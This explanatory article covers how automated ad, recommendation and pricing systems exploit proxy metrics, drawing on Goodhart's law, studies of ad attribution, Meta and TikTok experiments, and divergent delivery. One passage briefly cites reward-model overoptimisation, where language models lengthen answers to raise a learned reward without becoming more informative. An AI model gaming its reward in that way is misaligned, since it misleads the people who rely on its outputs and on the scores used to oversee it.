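# What Automated Advertising, Recommendation and Pricing Systems Learned to Exploit

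## How an automated marketing loop works and how its measure comes apart from its goal

Automated marketing systems are programs that decide which advertisements people see, which posts, videos or products a website shows them, and what price a shop charges. Amazon introduced the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social media companies adopted the technique in the 2010s. These systems now make too many decisions for people to review each one. For example, the advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, handles billions of requests a day.

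In automated advertising, recommendation and pricing systems, a company picks a number it can record, such as clicks, and software tries different actions and repeats the ones that raise it. That number is rarely what anyone ultimately wants. An advertiser wants sales it would not otherwise have made, a user wants something worth reading, and a platform wants people to still be visiting in a year. The recorded number is a proxy for one of these goals. The arrangement works while the proxy and the goal rise together, and it has made a great deal of money. Problems start when the software finds an exploit, a way of raising the proxy that leaves the goal unchanged or lowers it.

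### One turn of the loop

Take a shop with two banner ads, A and B, and a program that decides which one each visitor to a website sees. For each ad the program stores an estimate of the click rate. A visitor arrives, and the program picks an ad, usually the one with the higher estimate. The website shows it. The program records a 1 if the visitor clicks and a 0 if not, then corrects its estimate for that ad:

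new estimate = old estimate + (response − old estimate) / n

The number n is how many times that ad has been shown, including the latest, so the rule keeps a running average. If ad A has had 2 clicks in 200 showings, its estimate is 1%, and a click on showing 201 lifts it to about 1.5%. The program then picks again for the next visitor. A closed loop is a system that acts, measures the response and changes its next action without a person approving each step.

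Industrial systems replace the two running averages with a model that predicts the response from facts about the person, the ad and the moment. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop at Kuaishou. Every hour, the system gathers the newest clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser is paying for) and uses them to train the previous hour's model further. Preparing the data and training take 29 minutes. The updated model then scores ads, taking 36 milliseconds per prediction, until the next update replaces it. People chose the target, wrote the code and tested the method before launch, but since then the loop has run by itself.

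None of these steps uses the shop's reason for wanting clicks. If the shop measured viewing minutes or revenue instead, the same program would favour different ads, but it still wouldn't use the shop's reason for choosing that measure.

### Tests, bandits and reinforcement learning

Companies use three methods to find out which action raises the number, and they differ in how much they leave to software.

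An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares a measured result. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions themselves. Kuaishou tested its new prediction model this way on 10% of its traffic for eight days and found 1.9% more revenue and 2.1% more conversions than with the old one. Such tests are routine in the industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the working knowledge of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It estimates that a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting between three days and three months.

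A person normally reads the result of an A/B test and decides whether to launch the change, so the test alone is not a closed loop. But a company that makes thousands of launch decisions a year by the same few numbers will drift towards whatever raises those numbers, much as a program would. How far it drifts depends on the people involved. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues assembled weighed test results alongside costs and benefits that no metric captured.

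In an evenly split test, half of the visitors get the worse version until the test ends. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, reduce that share by shifting traffic to the better option during the test. In a simple version, the program shows the current leader to 90% of visitors and picks at random for the other 10%. Suppose ad A has a true click rate of 1% and ad B has one of 1.5%. Over 100,000 visitors, an even split would yield 1,250 clicks, and showing only B would yield 1,500. Once the bandit has identified B as the leader, it gets 1,475 clicks per 100,000 visitors. Researchers call the shortfall against the best option "regret", and bandit theory is largely about keeping it small.

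Most marketing uses of bandit algorithms add context. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) illustrates this with news recommendation, where each article is an option, a click is the reward, and the program has information about the reader and the article. The program can therefore learn to show different articles to different readers. Li, Chu and colleagues describe such a system, built at Yahoo, in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). It got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context.

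Reinforcement learning stretches the loop over time. A bandit scores each choice by the response that follows it directly. A reinforcement learning system keeps a description of the current situation, its state, and looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, so as to raise the sum of all later rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ near 1, a video app can credit today's recommendation with next week's visit. This partly corrects short-sightedness, but it also rewards recommendations that change viewers in ways that make them click more.

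### Why companies measure a stand-in

Even sales, the simplest goal to feed directly into the loop, arrive too late and too rarely to fix the mismatch between measure and goal. In a Kuaishou dataset of 174 million ad clicks, 0.64% led to a conversion within 30 days, sometimes weeks after the click. A program that waited for complete results would be learning from month-old data about ads, prices and customers.

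Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, has the same difficulty with the value of sales. Its value-based auctions rank ads by a product of forecasts:

score = predicted click rate × λ × predicted conversion rate × predicted sales value

where λ is a bidding parameter. The last factor is the total a customer will spend within seven days of the click. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, followed 7.2 million clicks that ended in a purchase. Immediate purchases made up only 40% of the final value, and the share passed 60% after a day. (They sampled the clicks in a way that does not represent Taobao's business as a whole.) They then compared a model that waited the full seven days for correct totals with one that learned from each purchase as it happened, incomplete figures and all. The impatient model ranked clicks better,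 scoring 0.8165 against 0.8055 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Early, partial information beat late, complete information, so a company that insisted on the true figure would have lost money by it.

Goals less directly tied to sales are even harder to measure. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a platform may care about advertising income, contented users and perhaps civic aims, but that none of these helps it choose which post to show one person at one moment. Clicks, replies and viewing time do, because they can be measured for every post. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma for recommenders that aim at long-term satisfaction. The full reward may take several weeks to observe, while a short-term substitute reflects it only imperfectly. Most large companies also make more than one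 substitution. Part of the original aim can be lost at each step in the chain that Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by Partnership on AI, traces from a manager's aim, through a proxy for which data exist, to an objective function, the piece of code that the system maximises.

The stand-ins are mostly good, judged by the companies' own long-run measures. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. In 2012, Microsoft reviewed its own tests and found none in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts at the workshop thought that published work exaggerates such reversals because they make better stories, a warning that applies to any collection of failures.

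They also agreed on where reversals do occur: changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that press players hard for money, and some pricing experiments. In one case, Microsoft deliberately made its Bing search engine worse for some users. Those users put more effort into refining their queries, which looks like success when measured by the number of searches, but they gradually came back less often.

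This reassuring record compares a platform's short-run numbers with its long-run numbers, so it doesn't show whether users or the public gained. It also has the least evidence on very large effects, where the danger is greatest. Teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early when its effect is very large in either direction, so the tests that run for months tend to be those with moderate effects.

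### Four ways a proxy fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This observation became known as Goodhart's law, a name that came to cover several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

In their regressional variant, the measure is a noisy proxy that equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest measure also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. In advertising, the error is often luck. If 1,000 new ads all have a true click rate of 1% and each is shown 100 times, the luckiest will collect five or six clicks, and a naive program will rate it five times better than the rest.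 With more showings, its measured rate falls back towards 1%. The advertiser is disappointed and has wasted some traffic, but nothing has got worse. The well-known statistical remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average until there is enough data to move it away.

Extremal failure occurs when a system pushes a proxy beyond the ordinary range in which it tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two sources. Either the company fitted a rule that was too simple but worked well enough near the data, or the world works differently at the extreme. A shop that has always sent its customers one to three emails a month may find that each extra email brings extra sales. If its software follows that trend to thirty a month, it enters a range where the shop has no data and people block the sender. Collecting more data on one to three emails a month will not reveal this, so extremal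 failure is much harder to foresee than noise.

Causal failure occurs when trying to raise a measure breaks its link to the goal. A participant in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues gave an example. Past experiments show that engagement seven days after a change correlates with engagement at sixty days, so a team tries to raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The figure rises. But in the earlier experiments, people came back on day seven because they liked something, and that also brought them back on day sixty. The notifications prompt visits without giving people that reason to return. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar failure in language models, where longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting answers for length makes them longer without making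 them more informative.

In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own aims games the proxy on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the owner of the measure created the incentive, as with the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Online advertising has many such second parties, including sellers of advertising whose ads get credit for sales they did not cause. Narayanan's example is the ad with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates on ads are so low that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the auction software scores the ad as a success. It does not count the viewers who recoil and leave. Advertisers noticed this and made more such pictures.

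The four often occur together. In the earwax case, the advertisers knowingly supplied the pictures, while the loop selected among them and determined how many people would see them.

### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

Most marketing proxies measure revenue and clicks correctly but fail because they leave out annoyance and trust. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission must lead to a bad outcome, using content recommendation as its example.

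In the example, a designer cares about four attributes of a feed: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is their sum. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, and the software maximises their sum.

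For example, a feed might start with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Total utility is 16, and the squares add up to the budget of 100. As the software raises revenue and quality, it has to lower the other two. This helps at first, because the feed was short of revenue and had diversity to spare. Utility reaches 20, the most the budget allows, when all four attributes stand at 5. But the software can still raise the proxy. When revenue and quality reach 7 each, diversity and well-being are down to 1 each and utility is back at 16. The software stops when revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which leaves utility at 14.1, below where it began, even though the proxy rose throughout from 2 to 14.1.

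Here the loss has a limit, since the neglected attributes settle at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem drops that limit. It rests on these assumptions:

- All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so that at the limit more of one means less of another.
- People value every attribute, and more of each is always better.
- The proxy covers only some of the attributes and never changes.
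- The software pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (In the mathematics, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set.)

Under these conditions, maximising the proxy leaves utility below any given level, however low, if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever incomplete set of attributes the designer picked and whichever algorithm does the optimising. The proof also shows that where the compactness condition fails, software can maximise some incomplete proxy without a lasting loss of utility.

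Real companies can most easily escape two of these assumptions, that the proxy never changes and that the software optimizes it without limit. Managers revise their metrics, and Partnership on AI emphasizes that people supervise today's systems and can change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed this case and found that utility can rise at every step if the software does not waste resources and a person keeps resetting the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most. However, the software must not change the world much between one human correction and the next. A loop that retrains every hour, under managers who review its metric once a quarter, makes about two thousand updates between reviews, during which it can pass the point where utility peaks.

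### Mild selection helps, strong selection harms

A fixed budget caused the rise and fall in that example, but the same pattern appears without a budget when software picks the highest-scoring item from a set.

Give every item two properties. V is its value to the person who sees it. D is its bait, meaning whatever attracts clicks without serving that person, like a headline that promises more than the article holds. Let both be independent standard normal variables, so that each averages zero and mostly lies between −2 and 2. The proxy, say a click score, counts both alike: P = V + D. The goal takes the value and subtracts a penalty for bait that grows with its square: G = V − 0.5D². A little bait costs almost nothing and a lot of it costs a great deal. (Squaring also penalises items with far less bait than average, but a high score leaves few of those in the running.)

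Now ask what an item with score P is worth on average. Value and bait contribute equally to the score, so on average each accounts for half of it, P/2. Around that average each still varies, with variance 1/2. The expected square of the bait is its squared average plus its variance, P²/4 + 1/2. Putting these into the definition of G gives

E[G | P] = P/2 − ½(P²/4 + ½) = P/2 − 0.25 − P²/8

| Score P | Items that score higher | Expected value | Expected damage from bait | Expected goal |
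|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.5 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.5 | 3.375 | −0.875 |

The expected goal value rises to 0.25 at a score of 2, then falls to −0.25 at a score of 4, no better than at a score of zero. The more items the software chooses from, the higher the top score tends to be. The top score averages about 2.2 among ten items, which is close to the best score for the goal, and about 4.1 among 300. Large recommenders typically rank a few hundred candidates for each feed, so selection this strong is ordinary.

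An analyst who checked this proxy in advance would probably approve it, because the correlation between P and G across all items is a respectable 0.58 and higher scores go with better items over most of the range. Even an item with a score of 4 is expected to be better than one picked at random, whose expected goal is −0.5. Choosing by the proxy becomes worse than choosing at random only above a score of about 4.45, which one item in 1,200 exceeds. This is extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, since a straight line fits the middle of the data well enough but the squared term dominates at very high scores.

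This result depends on bait doing damage. If bait were harmless and the goal were simply V, the expected goal would be P/2, which rises without limit as P rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, proved a general version for a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with the goal varying more than the error. Among the very highest scores, the proxy stops being correlated with the goal, yet the goal keeps rising, a case they call benign. Ordinary noise therefore makes a measure less useful at the highest scores without making its pursuit harmful.

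The effect is different when errors have fat tails, meaning that enormous values turn up far more often than a normal curve allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the gap between proxy and goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, then among the top scores a higher proxy goes with a lower goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi added a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable items, and selecting on the proxy drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Online attention has fat tails. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which the most viewed video of a TikTok account had, on average, 64 times the views of its median video. This only suggests that the theorems apply to online attention, because they depend on the tail of the gap between attention and value, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such tails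 as future work.

### Four questions for each case

There is mathematical proof that a loop can ruin the goal it was built to serve, but showing that a particular loop did so takes evidence. Stories about algorithms gone wrong mix several kinds of event, including ordinary bad decisions by managers, and four questions can be used to tell them apart.

1. Did software pursue the measure automatically?
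2. Did the system find a route to a higher measure that its owner had not chosen?
3. Did an independent measure show that the goal suffered?
4. Was nobody in a position to see it while it ran?

The Bing experiment shows why the first two matter. Microsoft's staff degraded the search results on purpose, watched the outcome, and measured the harm to the goal. The experiment is good evidence that a count of searches can mislead, but it doesn't show what software finds when left alone.

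The earwax ads are a different case. Software pursued the click rate, and it is unlikely that anyone at an advertising exchange set out to promote pictures of toenail fungus. The case is weak on the third question. It is plausible that such pictures repel most people, and Narayanan argues that they harm the websites that carry them, but he gives no measurement of lost visitors or income. Without a second measure, one that the loop was not raising, someone who complains of an exploit may only be objecting to bad taste.

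The fourth question is who around the loop can see a harm and who can stop it. Users and publishers saw the earwax ads but had little power to remove them. The exchange had that power, but its software recorded clicks. A harm can therefore stay visible for years while everyone able to stop it is watching a rising metric.

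## Ads credited with sales they did not cause

Advertisers care more about sales than clicks, but the record of a purchase doesn't show whether the buyer would have bought without the ad. Companies use attribution rules to assign credit for a sale to ads the buyer saw or clicked. A common rule gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer clicked in the seven days before the purchase, while more elaborate rules divide it among several ads. These rules don't compare the buyer with a similar person who saw no ad, so they don't measure the ad's incremental effect, or lift, which is the sales that would not have happened without it.

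Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) point out in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that rules based on clicks can give an ad too little or too much credit. The ad gets no credit when someone sees it, doesn't click, and later buys the product in a shop, but full credit when someone clicks and buys, even if that person had already decided to buy. Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine, for example, is very likely to buy shoes on eBay whether or not an ad appears. This excess credit is especially damaging when software chooses the audience, because some audiences produce far more of it than others and the software moves money towards them.

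### Recent visitors and strangers

Suppose a shop can spend $200 to show an ad to either 1,000 people who visited its website last week or 1,000 strangers. Of the recent visitors, 10% would buy without the ad and 10.5% with it. Of the strangers, 1% would buy without it and 2% with it. The attribution rule credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

| | Recent visitors | Strangers |
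|---|---|---|
| Buyers without the ad | 100 | 10 |
| Buyers with the ad (credited sales) | 105 | 20 |
| Sales the ad caused | 5 | 10 |
| Cost per credited sale | $1.90 | $10 |
| Cost per caused sale | $40 | $20 |

For the same spending, ads shown to the visitors are credited with five times as many sales as ads shown to the strangers but cause only half as many. If the shop makes $30 on each sale before paying for ads, spending $200 on ads to the visitors brings in an extra $150 and loses $50, while spending $200 on ads to the strangers brings in an extra $300 and makes $100.

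Bidding software arrives at the wrong choice without any error in its predictions. It typically offers an amount for each chance to show an ad that depends on how likely the person is to buy:

usual bid = profit per sale × P(purchase with the ad)

This comes to $3.15 for a visitor and $0.60 for a stranger. The ad is worth only the difference it makes:

value of the ad = profit per sale × [P(purchase with the ad) − P(purchase without the ad)]

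That is $0.15 for a visitor and $0.30 for a stranger, against a price of $0.20 each. Training the model on more purchases won't help, because 10.5% is the correct forecast for a visitor who sees the ad. A more accurate model would only pick out the people most likely to buy more precisely. The software lacks data on similar people who saw no ad.

Contracts can create the same incentive. Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues describe, in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, campaigns in which the advertiser pays a targeting firm for each purchase that follows an ad. The firm buys the advertising space, so it earns most by finding the most purchases per dollar it spends. It has no financial reason to check whether the buyers would have bought without the ad.

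### What happened when companies withheld the ads

eBay tested its search advertising by switching it off. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that ads on searches containing the company's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay stopped buying them on some search engines, nearly all the people who would have clicked the ad used the free link to eBay instead. For other searches, the company stopped advertising in some parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The ads did win purchases from new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers, whose buying the ads did not change, and the average return was negative. Non-experimental estimates had put the returns several times higher.

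eBay is an unusually famous shop, and Lewis and colleagues call searches for its name an extreme example, though they add that the problem is general. A company with good data on its customers might also hope to correct for such differences without withholding any ads.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested that hope on 663 large US advertising experiments run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. (Moakler works for Meta, Facebook's owner.) In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Whenever the ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead. Comparing an ad with no ad this way also avoids divergent delivery, in which a platform shows two competing ads to different mixes of people.

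The researchers then ignored the control groups, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign. In a typical experiment, about a quarter of the test group never saw the ad, for example because they didn't visit Facebook at the right time. The researchers compared these people with those who did see it, using two methods to adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user. Matching compares people who were about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning models both who sees the ad and who buys. The table gives the median lift, as a percentage of what the people who saw the ad would have done without it.

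| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually improved on a plain comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't, but even the better one estimated the median lift in final steps at almost five times its true size. People who see more ads on Facebook also tend to be more active elsewhere online, and the delivery system selects those predicted to buy. Gordon and colleagues believe their data were close to the best any platform holds and better than what advertisers can normally use. The methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser than on those aimed at new prospects, as the shop's two audiences would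 suggest.

The Facebook study examines ways of estimating an effect, so it doesn't show how far budgets followed the errors. A study of TikTok's own advertising comes closer to showing this. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the number of new users that TikTok's attribution system credited to paid channels with the number experiments showed those channels had brought in. In the eight comparisons they publish, the credited number was 179% to 334% too high, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the credited users would have joined without that channel's ads.

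TikTok's staff used the experiments to correct the daily figures, and its teams then moved budgets and changed their traffic strategy. The share of users credited to ads that had not brought them in fell by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that the old figures had led TikTok to spend money in the wrong places, but the company did not keep a randomly chosen set of budgets on the old figures for comparison, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

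### Cheaper ways to score

When sales are too rare to train a model on, advertisers usually use clicks or website visits instead. Dalessandro and colleagues, most of whom worked for the ad-targeting firm m6d, compared the two in 58 campaigns. They showed ads to randomly chosen web browsers, then trained separate models to identify browsers with a click, a visit to the advertiser's site or a purchase. Across the campaigns, the click models were no better than chance at finding buyers. The visit models did well, and where purchases were scarce they often beat the purchase models. Almost half of the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million ads shown.

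They suspect that the industry made clicks a less reliable measure by pursuing them for years. As with the earwax pictures, designers made ads to attract clicks, using flashing images or promises of prizes, sometimes at the expense of the brand's message.

Visits are a better stand-in, but they exaggerate what an ad achieves. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, which places ads on some two million websites. Google withheld the ads from a random control group and used simulated auctions to work out who in that group would have seen them. The ads raised visits by a median of 17% and conversions by a median of 8%, in the campaigns that recorded each. In campaigns that recorded both, a 10% rise in visits typically came with only about a 5% rise in conversions, because the extra visitors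 were less likely to buy than those who would have come anyway. An advertiser who assumed that purchases rise by the same percentage as visits would spend too much.

Other stand-ins, such as clicks, can be faked outright. Suppose 10,000 showings of an ad cost $20 on either of two websites. On a news site, ten readers click, so each click costs $2. On the second site, the owner runs a program that imitates readers and clicks 100 times, so each click costs 20 cents. Software told to buy clicks as cheaply as possible will move its budget to the second site. The owner committed the fraud, but the software can send the site more money than any human buyer would have chosen to.

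Enquiry forms work in much the same way. If an insurer pays for each completed form, a supplier can fill them in with invented names or the details of people who never asked for a quote. The bidding software records a falling price per enquiry, while the insurer's sales staff ring numbers that nobody answers. The software will keep buying these enquiries until someone feeds the results of the calls back into it.

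A site owner can also raise a score without faking anything. Advertisers often ask for viewable ads, ones that stay on screen long enough for a person to see them. The owner can meet that standard by fixing ads in place while the reader scrolls, or by building pages that contain little besides ads. If the software buys viewable ads at the lowest price, these pages will look like a bargain even if their readers ignore the ads.

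Filters can remove fake clicks and form submissions, but not the 100 recent visitors who would have bought anyway, because those visitors are real customers who saw the ad and paid. An advertiser could therefore eliminate all fraud and still spend most of its budget on sales it would have made without the ads.

### Fully automated campaigns

In Meta's Advantage+ campaigns, software chooses the audience, manages the budget and tests different ads. *The Meta Report* (2025), by the advertising-measurement company Haus, compares these campaigns with ones that advertisers managed by hand. The report draws on 640 experiments on Meta ads, but many of these tested something else, and Haus doesn't say how many compared the two directly. Haus sells such experiments, so it gains when advertisers distrust the platforms' own figures.

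By Meta's figures, Advantage+ earned 2.4% more revenue per advertising dollar than manual campaigns. In the experiments, it earned 12% less per dollar from the advertisers' own online shops, even though it spent less per day. Lower spending normally raises revenue per dollar because the best opportunities come first. Manual campaigns did better for 58% of brands, but that is a narrow margin and the number of brands is unknown. If there were 50, chance alone would give manual campaigns at least that large a majority about one time in six.

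Advantage+ was 9% ahead of manual campaigns halfway through the average Haus test, level at the end, and behind once Haus had counted sales from the following days. An ad that reaches people who are about to buy could produce this pattern by bringing their purchases forward. Olivia Kory of Haus asks in AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)* whether the software is "targeting people who are already going to buy". Haus did not test this directly, and some of its data are evidence against it. Advantage+ spent about the same share of its budget on earlier visitors and customers as manual campaigns did, and slightly more of its effect came from new customers (70% against 65%). If Advantage+ does favour people who are about to buy, many of them must be new to the advertiser.

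### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

Many online ads do work. Of the 1,673 outcomes that Gordon and colleagues measured by experiment, 1,160 showed a statistically significant increase. Johnson and colleagues found significant gains in visits in 195 of 347 campaigns, and on average the gains persisted for at least four weeks after the ads stopped. The advertisers in both studies had chosen to experiment, so they may not be typical. Attribution can also give ads too little credit. Haus found that when Meta counted only sales that followed a click, it under-reported the effect of its ads by 15% on average.

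Software can learn to bid according to an ad's effect on sales if it has data from people randomly chosen not to see the ad. Lewis and Wong's *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) proposes building this randomisation into ad buying, then using the estimated effects to set bids and assign credit.

*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week test on LinkedIn's own marketing that randomly divided members between two systems. The old system chose ads by how likely the member was to respond, while the new one chose them by how much they were predicted to change the member's behaviour, and could show no ad if none was likely to help. The new system raised LinkedIn's measure of long-term value by 7.2% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 14.1%). It also explored more and divided budgets differently, so the gain can't be attributed solely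 to the new way of choosing ads.

LinkedIn's experience shows that predicting who will buy is different from predicting whom an ad will influence. Removing one group of facts about members made the model worse at forecasting who would convert, but not consistently worse at ranking members by the effect of an ad. In an early test, the new system appeared to perform poorly on total bookings because it withheld some ads and so delivered fewer than the old one. The engineers had to match the two systems' spending and delivery before they could compare the systems' choices.

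Meta now offers advertisers a setting, Incremental Attribution, that aims campaigns at sales the ads are likely to cause. In tests from July 2024 to June 2025, it typically returned 0.80 times as much per dollar as the standard setting, though the range of uncertainty included no difference. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) puts the figure for the following year at 1.26. Part of the improvement came about because brands that sell only through their own online shops gained most and made up more of the later sample. Brands that also sell elsewhere did about equally well with either setting.

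The main obstacle to measuring ads by experiment is the amount of data required. Lewis and colleagues work through a typical retail campaign that raises sales by 35 cents a person, enough for a 25% return on its cost. Purchases vary so much between customers (a standard deviation of $75) that a test on 200,000 people would miss the effect about three times in four. Detecting it reliably takes about two million people. Few advertisers can run a test that large for every campaign, let alone for every type of customer, which helps explain why they still use credited sales.

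Advertisers can use other advertisers' experiments to estimate the effect of a campaign that had no control group. Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model to do this on 2,226 experiments at Meta. It explained 88% of the variation in sales caused per dollar among campaigns not used in training, compared with 19% for attribution to the last click within seven days. The two methods differed much less in the decisions they led to. Last-click attribution led to a different decision from the experiment in 12% to 20% of campaigns, compared with 8% to 12% for the model. A manager who only has to make that decision may therefore lose little by relying on last-click attribution. Bidding software, however, has to set an amount for each person, so it needs the size of the effect, which last-click attribution estimates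 poorly.

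## Whom the delivery system chooses to show an ad to

An advertiser describes an audience, such as all adults in the United States, and sets a budget that is usually enough to reach only a small part of it. The platform's delivery system, not the advertiser, then picks the individual people who see the ad, one auction at a time.

### From a bid to a screen

Whenever Facebook has an advertising slot to fill for a user, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The highest bid doesn't always win. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, quote Facebook's explanation that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value". This combines the bid, an estimate of how often people take the action the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality and relevance to the user. Facebook keeps the exact formula to itself, but a simple version that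 leaves out quality is

value of one showing = bid per click × predicted click rate

Suppose a bakery that needs staff bids $1 per click and a clothing shop bids $2. Both ads compete to be shown to two users, Anna and Ben.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate, job ad | 3% | 1.8% |
| Value of showing the job ad | 3 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Predicted click rate, clothing ad | 1% | 1% |
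| Value of showing the clothing ad | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Winner | Job ad | Clothing ad |

The bakery wanted to reach both of them, and the software predicts that Ben is more than half as likely as Anna to click. But each auction has only one winner, so Anna sees the job ad and Ben sees a clothing ad. The competing ads change from one auction to the next, so Ben might see the job ad on another day, but a modest difference in predictions can still have a large effect on who sees an ad.

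The platform then uses people's responses to revise its predictions, which can make a chance result last. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click the job ad, at 2%, and the software first shows it to 100 of each. By luck, four men and one woman click, so the estimates become 4% for men and 1% for women. If the competing ads are worth 1.5 cents a showing, the job ad now wins auctions for men and loses them for women. Further showings bring the men's estimate back towards 2%, which is still enough to win. The women's estimate stays at 1% because women no longer see the ad, so there are no new responses to correct it. A bandit algorithm that kept showing the ad to some women would correct the mistake.

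An audience can also be skewed without lucky early clicks. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out what drives delivery. They ran one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics at the same time, with the same budget and no targeting by sex. On average, men made up more than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad, and women made up more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad. The difference was present from the start, before users' responses could have caused it. In another run, they swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

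To test whether software was analyzing the pictures, the researchers made some of them about 98% transparent. These looked like blank white squares to people, but the files still contained the pictures. Among US users as a whole, stereotypically masculine hidden pictures reached an audience of about 60% men, against about 45% for stereotypically feminine ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified the pictures itself and used the result to predict who would respond.

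### How the worse ad can win a test

In an A/B test, Facebook randomly assigns each user to be eligible for one of two ads, but the auction still determines which eligible users see it. If the software predicts that different people will respond to each ad, it shows the ads to different mixes of people. This divergent delivery can reverse the test's result.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate among frequent clickers | 5% | 6% |
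| Click rate among everyone else | 1% | 2% |
| Share of showings that go to frequent clickers | 90% | 30% |
| Click rate the advertiser sees | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Ad B is better with both groups, yet ad A wins the test. If both ads had reached the same mix of people, B would have won by one percentage point, whatever the mix. In general, if a is the share of ad A's showings that go to frequent clickers and b is the share of ad B's, the click rates in per cent are

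ad A: 1 + 4a  ad B: 2 + 4b

so A wins whenever a − b is more than 1/4. That threshold is B's advantage (one point) divided by the gap between frequent clickers and everyone else (four points). It shrinks as the ads become more alike. If B were better by only a tenth of a point, A would win with a share of frequent clickers just 2.5 percentage points higher.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why such reversals can be more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign. In an ordinary campaign, the software can stop showing an ad it predicts will do poorly. A test requires it to keep showing the ad, so it picks the people most likely to respond, and the weaker ad may end up with the better audience. The advertiser can't correct for this because the platform breaks down results by age and sex but not by the traits it uses to predict clicks.

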